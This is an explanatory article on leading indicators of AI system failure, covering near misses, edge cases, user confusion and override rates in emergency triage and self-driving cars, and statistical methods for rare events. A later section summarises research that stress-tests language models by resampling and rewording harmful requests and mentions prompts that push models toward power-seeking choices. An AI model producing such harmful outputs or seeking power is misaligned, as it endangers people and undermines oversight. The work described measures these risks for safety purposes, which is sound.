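# Leading indicators of AI system failure: near misses, edge cases, user confusion and override rates

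## What near misses, edge cases, confusion and overrides are

A leading indicator of AI system failure is a measurement taken before harm occurs and used to judge how likely the harm is. A lagging indicator is a count of harm that has already happened, such as deaths or crashes. The people who run AI systems mostly care about the lagging number, but they turn to leading indicators because serious failures are rare. A hospital may use an AI system for years before the system contributes to a death. That death provides only one data point, and counting it does not protect the patient who died.

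*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) explains the statistical part of this problem by comparing a whole industry with a single site. A regulator can measure an industry's safety by its fatality rate, because enough people die each year to give a meaningful rate. At a single site, years may pass without a death, and one death doesn't show that safety has got worse. The site's managers have to count something more frequent. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had numerous fires and several hundred escapes of hazardous material in the year before its fatal explosion.

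Crashes have been rare during the development of automated cars, so RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) proposed other measures, including traffic violations, a tendency towards near misses, and disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, which either the vehicle or the driver can start. A surrogate measure is a frequent event that people count in place of a rare one because they think the two rise and fall together. For AI systems in general, four candidates come up often: near misses, edge cases, user confusion and overrides.

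### The four signals in one hospital

Some emergency departments now use AI for triage, which means sorting arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the medical technology company Danaher, describes a system in three American departments. The system uses details such as the patient's age, vital signs and main complaint to estimate the chances of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission. Within seconds the nurse sees a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with an explanation. The nurse can assign a different level. Nine departments in Shanghai were piloting a comparable four-level system in the summer of 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*.

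In a hypothetical hospital with a system of this kind, a 58-year-old woman comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack. The system recommends level 4, the nurse accepts it, and two hours later the woman dies in the waiting room. This is the kind of serious failure that hospitals want to anticipate.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person's action or luck. The case above would be a near miss if the system still recommended level 4 but the nurse noticed that the woman was grey and sweating and sent her straight to a doctor. It would also be a near miss if nobody noticed but the waiting room happened to be empty, so a doctor saw her within ten minutes.

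The next patient has an implanted heart pump. Some of these pumps push blood in a steady stream, so the monitor may not detect a pulse, and the blood pressure field stays blank. If the training records included nobody like him, he is an edge case, a rare or unfamiliar situation at or beyond the limits of what the makers designed, trained or tested the system for.

Later that day a nurse types into the free-text notes that a man who bumped his head is on blood thinners. She wrongly believes the system reads the notes, so she accepts a level 4 that she would otherwise have questioned. User confusion is a false belief, like hers, about what the system is doing or can do.

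An override occurs when a person rejects, corrects or interrupts what an automated system recommends or does, such as when a nurse changes a recommended triage level from 4 to 2. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override. If nurses are shown 200 recommendations in a day and change 20 of them, the rate is 10 percent. For cars, opportunities are usually measured in miles driven. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reported agreement of 76 to 92 percent between AI triage recommendations and expert nurses. The override rate would be 8 to 24 percent if nurses acted on every disagreement, which they probably don't.

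### From hazard to harm

Some of these signals come earlier than others in the sequence of events leading to the death in the waiting room. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on safety science to divide such a sequence into four stages. The first is a hazard, a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A tendency to underrate heart attacks without chest pain is a hazard even while the software is still being tested. Once the hospital switches the software on, the hazard is in an environment where it could cause harm, which Wei and Heim call a situation. The third stage is a near miss, and the fourth is a harm event.

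They group hazards and situations together as "issues", and near misses and harm events as "incidents", partly for a practical reason. Testers can find an issue through evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before the system is used with any patients, whereas an incident only becomes visible once the system is in use.

On this scheme, the man with the heart pump is a situation, because nothing has happened to him yet and the system may well rank him correctly. The nurse's false belief about the notes is also a situation until a patient with a head injury arrives. Overrides are harder to classify. When a nurse raises the heart attack patient from 4 to 2, the change is both an override and a near miss, so a hospital that adds up its warning signals will count the same event twice.

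A precursor is any event or condition in a sequence that can end in serious harm, so the term covers near misses, edge cases, user confusion and overrides. The conditional probability of harm is the chance that a precursor, once it has occurred, leads to serious harm. If the hospital underrates the urgency of 500 dangerously ill patients and one of them dies because of the delay, this probability is 1 in 500.

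*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety to AI, holds that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors rather than from a sequence of precursors like this one. The woman's death required a wrong recommendation, but probably also a full waiting room, a tired nurse and no rule about rechecking people who wait. Any of these can be present for months without the others. The sequence is still useful for classifying what someone has counted, as long as readers don't assume that each stage automatically leads to the next.

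Hospitals use "near miss" more narrowly than Wei and Heim do. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM) uses the term only when the error doesn't reach the patient. For example, someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line, but a colleague notices before the infusion starts. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, ACEM calls it a "no harm incident". IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions* makes the same distinction, so a wrong pill that the patient recognises and refuses to swallow counts as an incident, not a near miss. Under Wei and Heim's broader definition, all three cases are near misses.

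Wei and Heim cite Mansouri and colleagues (2016), who found that 82 percent of reported safety incidents in a hospital's MRI service caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. "No harm" is a wider category than ACEM's near miss, so ratios from different hospitals may not measure the same thing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that definitions of an AI incident, including legal ones, also disagree on whether to include unrealised harm.

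The meaning of "leading" is also disputed. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes near misses as lagging indicators because they reveal a weakness in the defences only after something has gone wrong. Its leading indicators come from routine checks, such as the share of critical alarms that work when engineers test them. Hopkins found three different ways of separating leading from lagging indicators in the guide. He concluded that the distinction is largely irrelevant for judging how well a site manages safety, and that what matters is whether the events are frequent enough to count. Near misses are still leading indicators in the sense that they come before harm, which is the sense that matters for early warning.

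### What each signal assumes, and what it gets mixed up with

If the system gives a sprained wrist level 5 where a careful nurse would have given it level 4, the error is harmless. The patient waits a little longer with a sore wrist, and even bad luck would not make the delay fatal. An error is a near miss if someone would have been harmed without the rescue. People will disagree about which errors qualify because they are judging something that didn't happen.

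How these terms are defined can change the counts a lot. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four real-world studies, all of rule-based tools. Chan and colleagues counted under-triage, which means giving a patient less urgency than the condition needs, only where the missed urgency could have caused harm, and found a rate of 2 percent. Liu and colleagues used a broader definition and found 17.2 percent, or 151 of 877 assessments. Only 21 of the 877 fell outside their definition of safe triage, and when they reviewed 21 critical assessments, they found no patient whose safety had suffered. The number of near misses could therefore be 151, 21 or zero, depending on the definition. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that under-triage may count as a near miss, but that seems too broad for most of the 151.

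People count near misses on the assumption that they share causes with accidents. HSE's guide relies on this assumption when it says that chance often decides whether a system failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome. The assumption fails when the frequent events have different causes from the accidents. Hopkins's example is the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable record on injuries that led to time off work but managed its major hazards poorly. A common misreading of the "accident triangle" (many minor accidents for each major one) treats falls and trips as if they had the same causes as gas explosions. Similarly, a hospital can't learn about its triage software by counting patients who slip on wet floors.

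An edge case is an unfamiliar input, such as an unusual patient, whether or not the system handles it correctly. An ordinary error is a wrong output on a familiar kind of patient. For example, the training data may hold thousands of men of 60 with chest pain, and the developer can estimate from test records how often the system gets them wrong. Using edge cases as a leading indicator assumes that new situations expose untested behaviour and that some of this behaviour will be bad. Sidhu and colleagues give a general reason to believe this: deployment can bring emergent behaviours, attacks and unplanned uses that earlier assessments did not anticipate. How much of the untested behaviour is bad remains open. A count of unfamiliar patients measures only exposure to new situations, and the system might handle every one of those patients well.

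User confusion is easily mistaken for dissatisfaction. A nurse who finds the screen slow and dislikes the advice may complain every week but never misuse the software, because she knows exactly what it can't do. The nurse who thought the system read her notes was happy with it, and a satisfaction survey would have scored her as a success.

Confused users may misuse a system or miss its errors. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe one way this could build up. People come to trust a system that is right most of the time, and severe failures are too rare to correct that trust, so people rely on the system more than the evidence warrants. Kasneci and Kasneci call this gap "calibration debt". The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a perspective article and does not measure how large the gap gets.

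An override can correct an error or introduce one, and the log entry may look the same either way. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the triage levels that nurses and two chatbots gave with those of physicians. Nurses matched the physicians for 53.1 percent of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1 percent and Grok 3 for 47.0 percent, though newer models have since replaced both chatbots. Replacing all of ChatGPT's levels with the nurses' would have lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, while replacing all of Grok's would have raised it by 6. In practice, nurses override selectively, presumably where they see a reason, so these figures don't give the share of overrides that would be wrong, but they are enough to rule out treating the nurse's level as correct by default.

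Overrides are usually taken to mark errors that people caught, though this may not always be true. They also leave out the errors that people missed, which are the ones that hurt patients. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality.

### Three questions for the evidence

A signal is useful as a warning only if it comes before the harm and somebody could have seen it at the time. This needs checking because an investigator who works backwards from a death can usually find something odd. Before the Longford explosion, the plant had an unusual cold-temperature incident that should have served as a warning but did not. Hopkins uses it to show that a one-off event can be well worth acting on and still be too unusual to turn into a rate. Warnings can also come late when they depend on people to report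 them. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

A leading indicator should rise and fall with the harm it is meant to predict. A hospital with more near misses per thousand patients should, other things being equal, also have more deaths from bad triage. None of the four triage studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed assessed adverse events, so they can't show whether this is true. Traffic Technology Today likewise reported that there was too little data on automated cars to work out how leading metrics relate to crashes. Kasneci and Kasneci call their proposed indicators illustrative rather than universally validated. Indicators can also be gamed. RAND wanted safety measures to be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable", as Occupational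 Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018) reported, and a department that rewards staff for low near-miss counts may get fewer reports rather than fewer near misses.

A signal may stop tracking harm when the system or its users change. In the three American departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels, 4 and 5, rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent after the AI system arrived. Comparing the number of level 4 and 5 patients who got worse before and after would therefore have meant comparing two different groups of patients.

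Users also change. Automation complacency occurs when the person supervising an automated system checks it less, usually after a run of good performance. Suppose the triage system is wrong on 10 percent of its recommendations, and the nurses catch 80 percent of those errors and never override a correct recommendation. The override rate is 8 percent, and 2 percent of recommendations go through wrong. A year later the software's error rate is the same, but the nurses catch only 40 percent of its errors. The override rate has halved to 4 percent, while missed errors have tripled to 6 percent of recommendations. A manager who watches only the override rate will think the software has improved.

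## How the rate of rare harm can be inferred from frequent lesser events

### Why counting the harm itself fails

Suppose a hospital's triage system has sorted 3,000 patients and none of them has died because of a wrong recommendation. The risk of such a death may be zero, but it could also be 1 in 5,000, because at that rate the hospital would still be more likely than not to see no deaths among 3,000 patients. The hospital can only work out which risks are too high to fit its record.

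Call the risk per patient p. If one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance that n patients in a row avoid this fate is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 patients, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

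Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The rule works for samples above about 30. For smaller samples, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26 percent for ten patients, compared with 30 percent under the rule of three. A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for harm (*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*). If the hospital would trace only half of such deaths to the software, its upper limit doubles to 1 in 500.

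In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to automated cars. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

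That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars. Reported crashes of all kinds are about 170 times as common as deaths, so the same test for crashes, assuming none occur, takes only 1.6 million miles.

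Fleets have grown since then, and Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, reported an American death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025 in its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the rule of three requires 273 million miles without a death, so Waymo's mileage would still have been a little short even if its fleet had had no deaths.

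Waymo's figures for Atlanta show how much sooner lesser events become informative. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles that its cars drove there. A human driver would have had about a 30 percent chance of having none, so a zero would prove little. Airbag crashes were common enough for Waymo to find a statistically significant reduction of 94 percent from the human benchmark. The Atlanta data can't establish whether deaths fall in proportion to airbag crashes.

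Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 percent in these calculations means cars with a death rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It is easily misread as the probability that the cars are safe enough. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about how safe the cars are, and Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious way to supply one. The assessor states only how confident they are that the cars meet some engineering goal, and the method fills in the rest of that belief in the least favourable way.

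Suppose the goal is for self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. By their formula, an assessor who was 90 percent sure before the road tests that the cars met this goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started out 50 percent sure needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Fewer test miles are therefore justified only if there are sound reasons for the higher starting confidence, such as reliable checks on the emergency braking software. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, although manufacturers keep updating the software and moving the cars to new roads.

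The upper limit is also a poor estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later calculations for the sake of caution can backfire. Suppose nurses working without software make a fatal error with 1 patient in 2,000, and a hospital's triage system has handled 3,000 patients with no deaths. If the hospital uses the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 as the system's death rate, it will conclude that the software doubles the risk and switch it off.

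Developers of language models can collect trials much faster than carmakers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of removing the old model's answer from past conversations and having the new model write another. Across the GPT-5 models that OpenAI studied, the median estimate of how often a bad behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst estimates by a factor of about 10. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of including one such failure.

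### From precursors to expected harm

Near misses and other precursors are common enough to count, but a hospital still has to convert the count into deaths. The precursor model does this with one multiplication for each type of precursor:

expected harms per year = sum over all types of (precursors per year × conditional probability of harm)

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 dangerous errors a year and 1 in 1,000 causes a death. The rest end harmlessly and are counted as near misses. The hospital should expect 2 deaths a year. A software update then halves the errors to 1,000 a year but quadruples the chance that an error is fatal, to 4 in 1,000. The hospital should now expect 4 deaths a year, even though its near misses have fallen by about half.

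An update could do this without making any one kind of error more dangerous. Suppose 1,800 of the original 2,000 near misses involved slow infections, where a delay has almost no chance of killing the patient, and the other 200 involved heart attacks, where the chance is 1 in 100. The update cuts the infection errors to 600 but doubles the heart attack errors to 400. Near misses fall to 1,000, while expected deaths rise from about 2 to about 4. This is why the model treats each type separately. The conditional probability can also rise within a single type, for example if nurses come to trust the updated software and catch fewer of its errors.

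The conditional probability is the least certain part of the estimate, because it still depends on counting rare deaths. Two deaths among 2,000 near misses are consistent with any true probability between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 280, so next year's expected deaths could range from 0.2 to 7. Pooling records from many hospitals would narrow the range if their patients and procedures are similar enough. The sum also leaves out types of precursor that nobody has seen yet, which need a different kind of estimate.

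When deaths are too rare to give a reliable rate, the hospital can split the path to harm into steps that are each common enough to measure. For a dangerously ill patient, it could estimate the chance that the system underrates the case, the chance that the nurse then misses the error, the chance that the patient then waits more than two hours, and the chance that the wait is then fatal. Multiplying the four gives the patient's risk of dying this way.

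The rate for each step should come from the cases that reached that step, rather than from all cases. Suppose nurses miss 20 percent of the system's errors, and 10 percent of all patients wait more than two hours. Multiplying these rates suggests that 2 percent of errors are both missed and followed by a long wait. But if nurses miss errors mostly on crowded nights, when half the patients wait that long, the true figure is closer to 10 percent, and the hospital has underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly five.

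Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same logic to software. They send a model a batch of computer-generated prompts, score the severity of each response, and keep the prompts with the most severe responses. They make small changes to these prompts, keep only the changed versions whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat the process with a higher bar. If three rounds each keep the most severe tenth, and a fifth of the responses in a final round reach the target severity, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Direct sampling would need thousands of prompts to find one such response, whereas Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 for some estimates.

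Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for very long answers, and tested ten of them for endless repetition. These failures waste computing power but don't hurt anyone. The estimates hold only for the prompts that the method generates, and they changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently. The method also requires running a system repeatedly under slightly worse conditions, which is possible with a chatbot but not with patients in a waiting room.

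### Extrapolating from how close each event came

A count of near misses doesn't show how close each one came to harm. A patient whom the doctor reached with two minutes to spare counts the same as one reached with two hours to spare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a data set, uses these margins.

The analyst first needs a measure of how close each event came to harm. For traffic, a common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither driver reacted. A value of zero is a crash. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, calculates it from the sensor data of Waymo cars.

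Next, the analyst discards the ordinary events. Most driving leaves gaps of many seconds, and a curve that fits those gaps well can be badly wrong about gaps under half a second. Anis and colleagues divided the data into 20-second stretches and kept only the closest approach between two vehicles in each. The analyst can instead keep every event beyond a chosen threshold.

The analyst then fits a curve to the extremes that remain. There is a mathematical reason to expect a particular family of curves. Averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve, and in a similar way the largest of many independent values tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three shapes. A single formula covers all three:

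G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here x is the negative of the time to collision, so larger values are worse, and G(x) is the chance that the worst moment in a stretch is no worse than x. The analyst estimates μ (where the extremes are centred), σ (how widely they spread) and ξ (how quickly the tail dies away) from the data, then extends the curve to a time to collision of zero. The chance of a crash in any one stretch is 1 − G(0), which the analyst can calculate even if the data contain no crashes.

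In a made-up example with a simpler curve, a fleet has 10,000 events a year with less than 1.2 seconds to spare, 1,000 with less than 0.9, 100 with less than 0.6 and 10 with less than 0.3. The count falls tenfold with every 0.3 seconds, so extending the pattern to zero gives one crash a year. If the true factor were 8, four steps down from 10,000 would give 2.4 crashes a year, and if it were 12, about 0.5. Errors of that size are hard to rule out when the last count is only ten events.

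A bigger problem arises when crashes and close calls have different causes. Drivers who brake late produce a smooth range of gaps, from two seconds down to none. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, so his crash isn't part of that range, and data on late braking can't show how often people fall asleep at the wheel. A forecast based on that data will miss these crashes and be too low. The forecast can also be too high if drivers brake hardest when the gap is smallest, because close calls may then become rarer just before the gap reaches zero.

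The fit also suffers if conditions change while the data are being collected. Separate curves for rush hour and three in the morning may both be sound, but a single curve fitted to the mixture describes neither. Anis and colleagues therefore let their curve vary with the vehicles' speed, acceleration and braking. More flexible curves need more data, though, and close calls were already scarce in the short stretches they used.

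### Forecasting the rare failures of language models

A language model's answer either contains instructions for making a poison gas or it doesn't, so there is no obvious equivalent of a near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found an equivalent by sending the same request many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails 999 times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The share of attempts that succeed, called the request's elicitation probability, measures how close a refused request came to working.

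Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. In a test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line covers the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000, and extending it gives a forecast for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

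For the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request produces the harmful output) among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance instead of judging whole answers.

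The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Even these misses were small in absolute terms because the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores and not just the top ten, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme value method. Overestimating risk is usually the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

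The results were better on a more realistic measure, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how likely the worst system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) was to make the model choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had pushed the model past 50 percent, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

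These forecasts assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test set. The researchers checked their forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while people send deployed models billions of requests a day. The researchers expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has generated enough requests to check.

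Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a method that does not need a fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also found that a single attempt per request can miss most of the requests that a model will eventually answer harmfully. When they took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

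Rewording a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, an ordinary paraphrase raised the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have ranked the question among the safest requests in the set.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70 percent. But they split the requests at random, and all of them were versions of the same 309 questions, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of the same questions, but weak evidence that they work for new questions.

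### The person as a detector

Overrides need a different model, because somebody has to notice an error before overriding it. The override rate therefore depends on the person as well as on the software. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, and the false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the person overrides anyway. Then:

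override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

missed errors = e·(1 − d)

The earlier example of nurses growing complacent left out false overrides. Suppose the error rate is still 10 percent and nurses still detect 80 percent of errors, but they also override 5 percent of correct outputs (f). The override rate is then 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 percent. If detection falls to 30 percent, the override rate drops to 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 percent, while missed errors rise from 2 to 7 percent of all outputs.

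Better software could produce the same fall in overrides. The table keeps f at 5 percent and adds two more cases.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations (e) | Detection rate (d) | Override rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful nurses | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Complacent nurses | 10% | 30% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Careful nurses, better software | 3.3% | 80% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Less careful nurses, worse software | 20% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

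An override rate of 7.5 percent can occur with a missed-error rate of either 0.7 percent or 7 percent. The last row may be more worrying, because its override rate is the same as in the first row but its missed-error rate is almost six times as high.

The formula can be rearranged to give an override rate of f + e·(d − f), so the effect of a change in the software's error rate depends on how much more often nurses reject wrong recommendations than right ones. If the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, overrides rise from 12.5 to 20 percent with careful nurses, but only from 7.5 to 10 percent with complacent ones. If d and f were equal, nurses would reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, and the override rate would contain no information about the software.

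False overrides also make up a larger share of the total as the software gets better. *The First Positive* shows the same effect in a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test gives just one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct. For the careful nurses in the table, 64 percent of overrides are justified when the software is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it were wrong 0.1 percent of the time, fewer than 2 percent would be justified. The override rate would then be about 5 percent, and halving the software's errors from there would barely change it.

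The hospital can check whether the software has improved or the nurses have become complacent by reviewing some of the recommendations that nobody overrode. Suppose the override rate has fallen to 7.5 percent and a doctor reviews 500 accepted recommendations chosen at random. Assuming the doctor's judgement is reliable, the doctor will find about 38 wrong recommendations if the nurses have become complacent and about 4 if the software has improved.

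## Edge cases as a measure of what a system has not yet met

The precursor model can only add up precursor types that somebody has already seen. At Bletchley Park in the 1940s, Alan Turing and Irving Good found a way to estimate what remains unseen, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They realised that if many kinds of event have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

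### Counting the types seen once

Suppose a robotaxi company classifies each of its first 10,000 trips by the most unusual situation the car met, such as a street parade, a loose horse or a fallen tree. Most trips fall into a few common types, but 500 types have only one trip each. The company wants to know the chance that its next trip will be of a new type.

It can pick a past trip at random and pretend that this trip happened last. The trip would have been new only if no other trip shared its type, which is true of 500 trips out of 10,000. If the trips came in no particular order, the last one therefore had about a 5 percent chance of being new, and the next one has almost the same chance. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

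chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / all cases seen

The share of one-off trips, those whose type appears only once in the record, closely estimates the chance that the next trip will be of a new type. A type with probability p is absent from n trips with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a new type is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all types. The expected share of one-off trips is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). Matching terms in the two sums differ by a factor of (1 − p), which is close to 1 for rare types, and common types add almost nothing to either sum. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and for 10,000 trips it is below 1 in 10,000. Random variation in the sample matters more and could easily shift the estimate by a few tenths of a percentage point.

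The rule of three applies only to a single situation named in advance. If the company names a loose camel, for example, and doesn't meet one in 10,000 trips, the rule puts the rate of loose camels below about 3 in 10,000. The Good–Turing estimate covers the combined rate of all unseen situations. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) also draws this distinction. Here the combined rate is 500 in 10,000, so the company has probably yet to meet well over a hundred types of situation.

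### What the 5 percent leaves out

Most new situations on a road are harmless, but a simple count of them gives a pedestrian in a costume the same weight as a flooded underpass. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies Good–Turing estimation to machine learning and suggests weighting each type of situation by its consequences. In its example of a wearable sensor that recognises movements, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. This helps with types that are known but rare in the data, though nobody can assign a weight to a situation that nobody has thought of.

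The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its trips. If "animal in the road" is a single type, a loose horse doesn't count as new once a loose dog has been recorded. If the company also records the species, the weather and the time of day, nearly every trip is unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings of two people moving about. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of recordings in thinly covered types rose, although the data were the same. It might be sensible to split a type only where the system should behave differently.

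Pal and colleagues also report that about 95 percent of cases belonged to types with fewer than five examples, both in a set of movement recordings and among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. The high hospital figure partly reflects the small sample, since a diagnosis must account for nearly 2 percent of the admissions to reach five examples. They calculated both figures from each type's observed frequency rather than with the Good–Turing formula, so types with no examples count as zero.

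Like the forecasts of rare language model behaviour, the estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. It also assumes that cases arrive independently. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis at once. If a company filed all those trips under "blackout", that type would contain hundreds of trips, so it would add nothing to the count of one-offs, and the estimate would fall slightly just after a very large surprise.

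Operators can watch for changes like this by tracking how often surprises occur. In a series of posts that includes *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares this to how software teams decide when to stop testing. The teams plot the number of new bugs they find each week and release the software when the number is low enough. For a car, a rising rate of surprises may mean that the software has got worse or that the streets have changed. Koopman would leave out ordinary bugs, where the engineers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly, and disengagements unrelated to an unforeseen situation.

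### Thin and heavy tails

If a company fixes every surprise it finds, how much less likely the next one becomes depends on how many types of surprise there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cases in which cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and the company tests them for a billion miles. The table adds the number of one-offs each case implies.

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
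|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

With the thin tail, the company sees each type about ten times, fixes all 100 and has almost nothing left to find. With the heavy tail, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different. Fixing them all still leaves about 99,000 types, so the distance between surprises grows by only 1 percent. In its 220 million driverless miles, Waymo would have uncovered about 0.2 percent of these types.

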